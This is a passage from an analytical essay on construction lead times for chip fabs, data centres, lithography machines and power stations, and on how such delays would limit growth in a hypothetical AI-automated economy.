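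The effect on production was weaker still. From December 1941, a Soviet defence worker who quit without permission could go to prison, and about 200,000 people a year came before military tribunals for it. Harrison thinks the economic effects were probably limited, and that compulsion helped mainly by convincing people that everyone else was doing their share. Extra food and Russian national feeling also kept people at work. Output per worker in the munitions industries at least doubled, but it also rose sharply in the other countries at war. In Soviet coal mining, output per worker fell, for the same reasons as in Britain, Germany and Japan.

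The Soviet government seems to have recognized some of these limits. Stalin's war cabinet set up prison colonies for 225,000 people next to industrial plants, but these prisoners typically worked in mining, logging and construction. The uranium company Wismut also came to rely more on pay than on conscription.

Punishing managers could make a factory take longer to reach its planned output. In 1930 the Red Putilov works had orders to make 12,000 tractors in a year. In June the police arrested its technical director, who had run daily operations since 1923, on a charge of sabotage, and in September the factory's director lost his job for missing the target. The arrest did not supply the missing parts, and it removed the person who knew the factory's production best. It also gave managers at other plants a strong reason to announce that a factory was finished before it was.

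## Chip factories and data centres

Investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to *AI data centers*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Companies have opened large data centres, which are buildings full of computers, within a year or two of starting work. The chips in those computers come from factories called fabs, which take longer to build and then need more time before most of their chips work.

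### How a chip factory reaches full output

Builders start with the shell, which needs thick concrete floors because vibration can blur the patterns that the machines print. They then fit out the clean room, where fans and filters remove nearly all the dust, and lay pipes for gases, chemicals and very pure water. Next, technicians install the production machines. During qualification, engineers run trial wafers, the silicon discs on which a fab makes its chips, and adjust the machines until the chips pass their tests. The fab then has to raise its yield, the share of chips that work.

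Companies rarely publish dates for every stage, and the stages overlap, so these figures for a large modern fab are only a rough guide.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Shell | 10 to 15 |
| Clean room | 6 to 9 |
| Installing the machines | 6 to 16 |
| Qualification | 3 to 9 |
| Rise in yield | 6 to 12 or more |

A simple model shows why yield matters so much for AI. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of chips with no defects is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre.

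| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

A new fab can make phone chips at a profit while it is still almost useless for large AI chips. But makers can switch off the faulty parts of a big chip and sell the rest, so yields are higher than they would be if every part had to work.

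An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and spends about three months in the factory. An engineer who changes an early step may wait most of that time to find out whether the chips are better. If each three-month cycle halved the defects, cutting them from 0.5 to 0.1 would take about seven months. With more money, engineers could run more trial wafers and move them to the front of every queue, but each wafer would still need every step in order.

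### Construction times by country

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers about 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Region | Average days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
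| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| South-East Asia | 781 |

Size seems to make little difference to how long a fab takes to build, as Koeva Brooks found for American factories in general. China's 32 largest fabs took 655 days on average, less than the average for all its fabs.

The average time to build a fab in the United States rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. More complex chips cannot be the main reason, because Taiwan was building some of the world's most advanced fabs in the 2010s and took 642 days. VerWey partly blames American permits, but he counts from the start of construction, so permits obtained before then cannot have lengthened his figures.

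Permits that a fab needs later could still cause delay. VerWey cites an Intel fab in Oregon that made 150 to 200 changes to its equipment and processes under a flexible air permit. Intel said the permit saved hundreds of working days. Lack of practice is another likely cause of delay, since the United States built 55 new fabs in the 1990s and only 22 in the 2010s. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* reports that few American builders have the experience to deliver a large fab.

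Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, puts the total time to build one at 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The American time is twice the Taiwanese, compared with 1.4 times in VerWey's data for the 2010s. Exyte's totals include design and permits, which probably explains part of the difference. The company also points out that American crews do not work around the clock.

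Slow construction is only one reason American fabs have opened late. TrendForce, a market research firm, listed delays at all three big new projects: TSMC's in Arizona, Intel's in Ohio and Samsung's in Texas. Intel has since postponed its Ohio opening from 2026 to 2030 or 2031, mainly to save money while it looked for customers.

### TSMC in Arizona and Kumamoto

TSMC built its first fabs in Arizona and in Kumamoto, Japan, at about the same time. The dates are approximate.

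| Event | Arizona | Kumamoto |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | May 2020 | November 2021 |
| Construction begins | April 2021 | April 2022 |
| First machines arrive | December 2022 | October 2023 |
| Volume production | November 2024 | December 2024 |
| Total | 54 months | 37 months |

Builders in Arizona took 20 months to get the fab ready for its first machines, only two months longer than in Kumamoto. The Arizona project lost six months before construction started and another nine after the machines began to arrive.

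The later delay came partly from the shortage of skilled installers. The Arizona fab's chips are also harder to make. They were close to the most advanced that TSMC sold at the time, and they take many more steps than the older types that Kumamoto makes for cars and cameras. In Kumamoto, crews worked day and night, and TSMC's partner Sony already ran a chip plant next door. Because the two projects differed in so many ways, we can't tell from comparing them how much of the gap was due to the country.

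TSMC's Arizona fab had high yields from early on, probably because it copied a process that TSMC's engineers had already spent years improving. Tesla did much the same in Shanghai, where it built a car it was already making in California.

### The wait for lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's pattern on a wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine fills 40 freight containers.

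A buyer waits more than a year for an EUV machine, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. By mid-2026 ASML had sold nearly all the machines it could make in 2027 and had many orders for 2028. Building and testing a machine had recently taken about 22 weeks, and the company was trying to cut this to 15 or 16.

The cut takes only six or seven weeks off the buyer's wait, but it could raise output a good deal. If clean-room space is the limit, ASML can build about 1.4 times as many machines in the same rooms. ASML (2026) expected to make about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year and planned 30 per cent more for 2027. It was considering another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 110. Its suppliers would have to keep up, especially Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors. ASML saves part of the time by doing fewer tests, so its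 customers may find more of the faults themselves.

ASML has less reason than the toolmakers of 1940 had to fear that orders will collapse in the next few years. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said on an earnings call that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 or even 2030.

A chipmaker that ordered an EUV machine in late 2026 could expect it in 2028. If it started building a new fab at the same time, the building would be ready for machines in about mid-2028, so the wait for the machine might not delay the fab. A chipmaker that already had an empty clean room would be delayed for the whole wait.

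### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips hold the data that a processor is using. AI processors need a fast type called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes up about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same capacity. If a memory maker moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM, it gives up 20 of every 100 units of ordinary memory and gets fewer than 7 units of HBM. The AI boom therefore left phone and computer makers short of memory. Memory makers had also cut their investment after losing billions of dollars in a 2023 glut.

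In October 2026 the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix predicted that demand would exceed supply through 2030. It cited the difficulty of the newest processes and how long new plants take to build, according to TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* that Samsung also expects the shortage to last for years. By then SK Hynix had signed long-term contracts for more than half of the capacity it planned for 2027 and 2028. One of its new plants, which costs $13 billion, will not open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

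SK Hynix predicted that the memory shortage would last until 2030 just after its quarterly revenue reached a record $78.3 billion, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because buyers who expect one will sign contracts at high prices. TrendForce expects prices to stabilize in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, when factories begun during the shortage should open. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* explains that TrendForce's forecast is based mainly on weaker demand, because high prices have already put off buyers of phones and computers. A new memory plant takes two years or more in both forecasts, which differ mostly in how fast demand will grow.

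### How xAI built Colossus

xAI's first data centre in Memphis, called Colossus, became famous for the speed of its construction. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for the sale of shares by the company that now owns xAI, says the first group of computers was online in 122 days. It compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on a new site.

Colossus looks about six times as fast in this comparison, but xAI moved into an empty factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. The factory already had a roof, floors, roads and an industrial power supply.

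Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to date the work. It puts the start at 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site, and estimates that 100,000 chips were running by 2 September. That is 131 days, close to the company's figure. Installing the computers took only a small part of that time. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, says training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived.

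The 122 days leave out the search for a site, the talks with the city and, above all, the wait for the chips. It takes roughly half a year to get from a blank wafer to a finished computer with AI chips in it, so most of the chips must have been in production before xAI started work on the building. Some had been meant for Tesla. In June 2024 CNBC reported on emails in which Nvidia staff said that Elon Musk, who runs both Tesla and xAI, had sent 12,000 of Tesla's chips to his other companies.

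The measured build time also ended before much of the permanent equipment was installed. Some of the power came from temporary gas turbines. The site first reached its full 340 megawatts in July 2025, 15 months after work began. When xAI replaced its temporary chillers with cooling towers that September, the site's estimated computing power fell by about a quarter for nearly two months. xAI was still connecting a third substation that autumn.

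### Larger data centres

xAI's second Memphis site is much larger, and at least three different construction times are in circulation for its first group of computers. SpaceX gives 91 days. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives six months to reach 200 megawatts, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to 28 February 2025 and has the computers running by 19 October, nearly eight months later.

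Epoch's images explain most of the difference. On 8 September, a little over six months after land clearing began, the site had enough cooling for 200 megawatts, but the turbines were not fully connected. If the computers started between then and 19 October, a 91-day count must have begun in June or July, more than three months after land clearing began.

SemiAnalysis says other large sites, including Oracle's and OpenAI's, took about 15 months. Compared with Epoch's figure, that gives xAI a compression ratio of about 2, much like Tesla's in Shanghai. Even this ratio may overstate xAI's speed, because xAI again started with an existing building. It also put its turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. It later faced a lawsuit over nearly 30 turbines without permits, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

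Epoch AI estimates that the second site's computers reached 946 megawatts in June 2026, about eight months after the first group started. SemiAnalysis had thought the site could reach a gigawatt only three months after its first 200 megawatts.

GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that, according to Epoch AI, the largest American sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Some of the dates behind these figures are projections. If Epoch AI cannot see when a building starts operating, it assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place.

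Data centres are built faster than fabs partly because their most complicated parts arrive finished. The computers come in racks already assembled and tested at a factory, and the first rows can start running while crews fill the rest of the hall. Operators also don't have to spend time raising the yield, the share of chips that work, as they would in a new fab.

Companies also save time by reusing sites that already have a power supply. OpenAI's Stargate project plans a data centre at a former car plant in Lordstown, Ohio, which has a connected substation. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that Lordstown has since banned future data centres, so local opposition can cancel out the time saved.

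### Why a finished data centre can still wait for chips

A company with an empty building and enough power could start fitting out a data centre in January 2027 and have it ready by the summer. If the chips had to come from a fab that TSMC announced the same month, volume production would begin in early 2030 at Kumamoto's pace or in mid-2031 at Arizona's.

AI companies have mostly avoided this wait by outbidding other customers for the output of existing fabs. This helped the record for computing power at a single site to double every seven months after August 2024. The record for electrical power doubled every ten months, and better chips account for much of the difference. Outbidding leaves less for other customers, and once AI companies are buying most of the suitable output, further growth depends on new fabs and better chips.

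SpaceX plans to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab. Its long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, about a thousand times what its second Memphis site draws. SpaceX says the partners have not yet set a timetable for any specific project.

In its filing, SpaceX names chip manufacturing, data centres and power generation as the main limits on AI's growth, without ranking them. In October 2026 the most prominent complaints were about memory. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Musk warned of a chip glut from China in 2028* calls EUV machines the biggest bottleneck in chipmaking. Chinese memory makers are barred from buying these machines, which limits how much China can add to the supply of advanced memory.

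Even large buyers of memory disagree about how long the shortage will last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, doubts that supply will exceed demand even by 2029, while Musk expects Chinese factories to be producing large volumes in 2028. Both have an interest in the answer, since Nvidia's sales depend on investors believing that the AI boom will continue, and Musk's companies would benefit if memory makers lowered their prices. Musk's forecast helped set off a sell-off, and by the next day SK Hynix had lost about an eighth of its value, although buyers still could not get more memory.

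## How delays add up and how far they slow growth

An AI company may wait for chips from a fab that is waiting for a lithography machine, whose maker is waiting for mirrors. Most products depend on a chain like this. The hypothetical pump factory took 36 months from decision to first output, or 11 in an emergency. Both times would have been longer if its machine maker had also had to wait for steel, electricity or skilled workers.

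### From ore to pumps

If nobody in the country has anything to spare, the first pump needs a new mine, a new steelworks, a new power station and newly trained staff.

| Step | Can start after | Ordinary months | Emergency months | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine, from discovery | – | 188 | 36 | average of recent mines; Ambrosia Lake uranium |
| Steelworks | – | 30 | 30 | Gary, Indiana |
| Coal power station | – | 60 | 27 | Bull Run; Shawnee |
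| First steel | mine, steelworks, power | 3 | 1 | assumption |
| Machines | first steel, design, permits | 16 | 8 | pump factory |
| Factory building, with design and permits | – | 28 | 7 | pump factory |
| Staff | – | 48 | 3 | apprenticeship; wartime course for one machine |
| Installation and commissioning | machines, building, staff | 6 | 3 | pump factory |

The steelworks takes 30 months in both columns because Magnitogorsk, built with forced labour, was no faster than Gary.

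In ordinary times the critical path runs through the mine and takes 188 + 3 + 16 + 6 = 213 months, or nearly 18 years. In an emergency it takes 36 + 1 + 8 + 3 = 48 months. The next table repeats the calculation for companies that start with progressively more in place. In the emergency column, the known deposit also has old workings, and miners can reach the ore in six months.

| Already in place | Ordinary months | Slowest branch | Emergency months | Slowest branch |
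|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 213 | mine | 48 | mine |
| Known deposit | 85 | power station | 42 | steelworks |
| Also spare power and steelmaking capacity | 54 | staff | 18 | mine |
| Also a stock of steel | 54 | staff | 11 | machines |
| Also trained staff | 36 | machines | 11 | machines |
| Also spare machines | 34 | building | 10 | building |
| Also an idle factory | 6 | commissioning | 3 | commissioning |

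Knowing where the ore is shortens a project by more than ten years in ordinary times. In an emergency it saves only six months, because the steelworks then becomes the slowest branch of the project. Having a stock of steel does not shorten the ordinary project, because its machinists would still be in training.

Stocks can also run out before new supply arrives. In an emergency, a company with a stock of steel and a known deposit makes its first pump in month 11, but the new steelworks delivers nothing until month 31. The stock has to cover the machines and 20 months of pump-making. If it covers only eight months of pump-making, the factory stands idle for a year. One company can avoid this by buying steel elsewhere, but that doesn't work when the whole economy is expanding.

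The totals are also correct only if every branch finishes on time. If five branches each have an 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, and their problems are unrelated, the chance that all five will be is 33 per cent.

### A toy model of growth with a delay

The chain is a loop, because the mine needs excavators and the steelworks needs machines, and both are made of steel. How fast an economy can grow depends on how much new capital its existing capital produces each year and how long the new capital takes to start working.

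Suppose each dollar of capital produces r dollars of new capital a year, the owners reinvest all of it, and new capital starts working after L years. The capital that starts working today was paid for L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL), where g is the growth rate. So

g = r × e^(−gL)

With r = 0.79 and a delay of one year, g is 0.49. At that rate, the economy a year ago was 61.5 per cent of its present size, and 0.79 × 0.615 = 0.49. Both rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.79 means that capital grows 2.2-fold in a year.

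| Delay (years) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 2.9 |

This is a toy calculation with one kind of capital and no limit on land, ore or customers, but it shows why a five-year delay doesn't add five years to each doubling. New projects start before earlier ones finish, so new capital arrives continuously.

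Long delays reduce the value of better technology. Doubling r raises growth by about 65 per cent, from 0.59 to 0.97, when the delay is half a year, but by only a third, from 0.24 to 0.32, when the delay is five years. Halving the five-year delay would raise growth slightly more than doubling r.

The delay in this formula is shorter than the construction time because builders spend the money gradually. If they spend evenly over a year, materials bought on the first day sit unused for twelve months and those bought on the last day for almost no time, so the average delay is six months. This halving applies only to the construction period. If the finished plant then waits four months for a transformer, the full four months are added to the average, because all of the plant's capital is idle.

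### Binder's estimate for an automated economy

The figure of 0.79 comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving. He asks how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work but used today's production methods.

Binder starts from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. He adds data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry needs, and how fast they wear out. He then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest if it reinvests everything, a problem that the mathematician John von Neumann first solved.

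Suppose one industry uses 50 cents of materials and needs 60 cents of capital for each dollar of annual output, and a tenth of that capital wears out each year. After paying for materials and 6 cents of repairs, it has 44 cents left. Reinvesting that expands capacity by 0.44 / 0.60 = 73 per cent a year. Binder does this calculation for all the industries at once.

The table gives his results for plants that run around the clock, apart from maintenance. Each row adds an assumption to the one above.

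| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| The economy has to build the robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to start working, structures 6 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The toy model reproduces the effect of delays quite well. With a half-year delay on everything and no increase in mining costs, Binder's full model gives 0.58 and the toy model gives 0.59.

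Binder defends the short delays he uses by citing Tesla's Shanghai factory, though he treats its 168 working days as calendar days. This error matters little because his six-month delay is an average, which allows about a year for construction.

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which the present one lacks. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1 per cent of American output to 17.1 per cent, a factor of 16. American toolmakers raised their output 7.7-fold between 1939 and 1942. At that pace, a 16-fold increase would take about four years, though the toolmakers had idle shifts to draw on.

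In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a later summary, Binder estimates that electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Growth is slow at first because the electricity industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. The estimate for the first doubling is much more cautious than the one-year doubling the series is known for.

Even that would be very fast by historical standards. South Korea's capital stock once grew by about 13.2 per cent a year, which *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* cites as a benchmark for rapid growth. At that rate, a capital stock doubles in five to six years. American electricity demand did not double between 1939 and 1945, even with rearmament and war. But both countries had to find human workers, and the United States was trying to win a war rather than maximize growth.

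### Two other estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar answer a year earlier by simpler methods. In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they call a rough research note, they estimate that the number of robots could double about once a year with current physical technology.

One of their methods compares American manufacturing's annual output with its capital. In 2022 the output was worth about half as much as the capital, so the industry would need about two years to reproduce itself. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. They give delays little weight in this estimate because they argue that determined owners can build factories in under a year. In the toy model, a one-year delay lengthens a doubling time of one year to about 1.6 years.

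Their other method is to calculate how soon a robot earns back its cost. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks, at a very high cost, so they lengthen the estimate to one or two years before allowing for cheaper AI labour.

Binder's and Forethought's estimates agree, but this is weaker support than it looks because the two are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague for suggesting the first method.

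Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that by the end of 2030, making 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. It assumes that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 but that people still run the factories.

Building factories would take up much of 2028. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with unlimited money, a new factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant would take six to ten months. They do not expect labour to add much to these times, because staff could train during construction.

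The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If robot makers took the world's entire supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 under extreme demand. That would be far faster than the machine tool industry grew in the Second World War, though reducers start from a much smaller base.

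### What if power stations and mines stay slow?

The first growth calculations in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* use one delay for all structures and another for all equipment, and his model of the first few years applies a single delay to every industry. Later in the paper he gives each industry its own delay, and growth is slightly faster, at 0.68 a year instead of 0.63. But these delays exclude all permit time and assume the fastest construction anyone has demonstrated. They also exclude order backlogs, so a large transformer takes the three months needed to make it rather than the years a buyer waits for one.

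The toy model can show what happens if some capital stays slow. Suppose power stations and mines make up a fifth of all new capital, and the other four-fifths has an average delay of half a year. If the slow fifth has an average delay of S years, then

g × (0.2 × e^(gS) + 0.8 × e^(0.5g)) = 0.79

| Average delay for the slow fifth (years) | Roughly equivalent construction time (years) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) |
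|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.47 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 2.8 |

Power stations that take five years to build, like many coal stations and China's reactors of familiar design, slow growth by only about a fifth. Those that take ten years, like Vogtle's reactors, slow it by about two-fifths. The economy can keep growing despite slow construction if it starts power stations early enough, but it has to start enough of them to supply a much larger future economy. With an average delay of five years, that future economy is six times as large, so power stations tie up a lot of capital before they produce anything.

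Binder's own calculations support the same conclusion. When he assumes an average delay of two years for structures and half a year for equipment, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46. His long-run result changes fairly little when construction is slow.

His estimate for the first few years is much more sensitive to delays, because nobody will have started the extra power stations in advance. With plants running around the clock and consumption held at today's level, his model doubles energy output in 2.4 years with no delay, 4.1 with a half-year delay and 5.6 with a one-year delay. Each extra year of delay adds about three years. At that rate, an average delay of 2.5 years would put the first doubling at roughly ten years. This extrapolation is crude, and it assumes that every industry is delayed as much as the power stations. But if all new stations took five years to build and none were under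 way, electricity output could not double in four years, however fast the other industries grew.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* tests what happens if mining becomes more expensive and finds that metals hardly matter, but this test does not show the effect of delays in opening mines. If the economy doubled every 1.2 years and new mines took the usual 15.7 years from discovery to open, a deposit found today would open in an economy about 10,000 times as large. The first few doublings would therefore have to rely on deposits that geologists already know about.

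Binder estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper and are still using nearly all of it. Reserves are 980 million tonnes, enough to double that stock. But doubling it in four years would take 200 million tonnes a year, nearly nine times current production. High wartime prices raised American copper output by only 14 per cent in two years.

The economy may not need nine times as much copper, because factories contain a different mix of materials from houses and cars, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one. Aluminium ore is plentiful, but smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, which is another reason the first doubling depends on power.

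### Why automation might cut the delays

The historical delays include a lot of waiting for customers, loans and permits, which is not a physical limit. Some also came from mistakes by inexperienced teams. Chinese reactor builders, for example, got much faster once they knew a design. AI systems could share such experience immediately, so the crew at every site would know what the best crew knew. The AI systems would also need no housing, recruitment or apprenticeships, and could work through the night.

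An automated economy could also avoid the slowest kinds of project by building solar panels, which come from factories and go up in identical rows, instead of dams and reactors. Binder finds that a grid running on solar power and batteries would slow growth from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, before counting delays, because it needs more capital. He later works out a much cheaper design, and Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) reports that this minimal solar system could double within weeks. That design assumes decades of engineering advances, so it is poor evidence about the first few years.

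Factory owners now build to last for decades because capital is cheap, but in an economy that doubled every year they would prefer flimsier buildings and machines. Robots also don't need offices. With changes like these and some older, less capital-intensive production methods, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means the economy would double every four to eight months. Binder admits that some of the inputs are guesses, including an AI model's estimates of how far each type of equipment could be simplified.

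When a step can't be shortened, the economy can run more copies of it at the same time. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip factories would hold back the rest of the economy. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that his data could hide a chip bottleneck by grouping chips into a larger industry.

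### Why some delays might remain

Even Binder's fastest scenario keeps some physical limits, including the time it takes concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure and chip factories to raise their yield. Testing also takes time, as K-25's engineers found with the barrier. AI might choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results.

*Counting Atoms*, an unsigned website, argues that these limits are severe. It estimates that even with maximum effort, doubling production would take five to seven years for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, four to five for gas turbines and three to four for transformers. It attributes this to slow processes such as polishing mirrors, which takes weeks per cycle, and casting turbine blades, which take two or three days to solidify.

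Those estimates look too long for at least two of the products. At the pace ASML is considering, its output of lithography machines would double in under three years, and Mitsubishi plans to double its turbine capacity in two years. These plans may slip, but neither company is making a maximum effort.

Another problem with the argument is that the time needed to make one item doesn't determine how fast output can grow. A furnace that needs three days per batch limits only its own output, and a company can buy ten more. The website's claim that new foundries need two or three years to stop producing so many faulty blades is stronger, because extra furnaces don't remove that learning period. An AI that had already run a good foundry might shorten it a great deal, provided the new foundry behaved the same way.

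Backlogs could be the most serious omission from Binder's delays. He is right that time spent in a queue is not physical production time, and a steadily growing economy would have enough capacity to avoid most queues. But queues are worst when demand suddenly jumps, as toolmakers' customers found in 1940 and 1950. The first years of automation would bring a much larger jump, affecting turbines, transformers and machine tools at once.

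Institutions may also be slow to change. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* points out that the driverless taxi company Waymo has working technology but will still need years to build vehicles and get approval in enough places. In IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Melonee Wise, a former executive at the robot maker Agility Robotics, says that signing up each new customer takes weeks or months, and that nobody has found a use for several thousand humanoids in one building. Her second objection would no longer apply if robots became as capable as Binder assumes.

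Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial boom but not stop it, because if one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become far richer within a few years. That argument is reasonable for the long run, but it applies less to the first doubling, when even a permissive country would probably need turbines, chips and lithography machines from places with stricter rules.

Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move into the remaining jobs. This assumes newcomers can learn those jobs quickly. If the remaining tasks were ones that now take a shipbuilder or process engineer five years to learn, production would run short of workers much sooner.

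Economists broadly accept that fully automating production would speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek find that the increase would be dramatic even if machines did no research. It is harder to predict whether full automation will happen. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* gives about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen this century.
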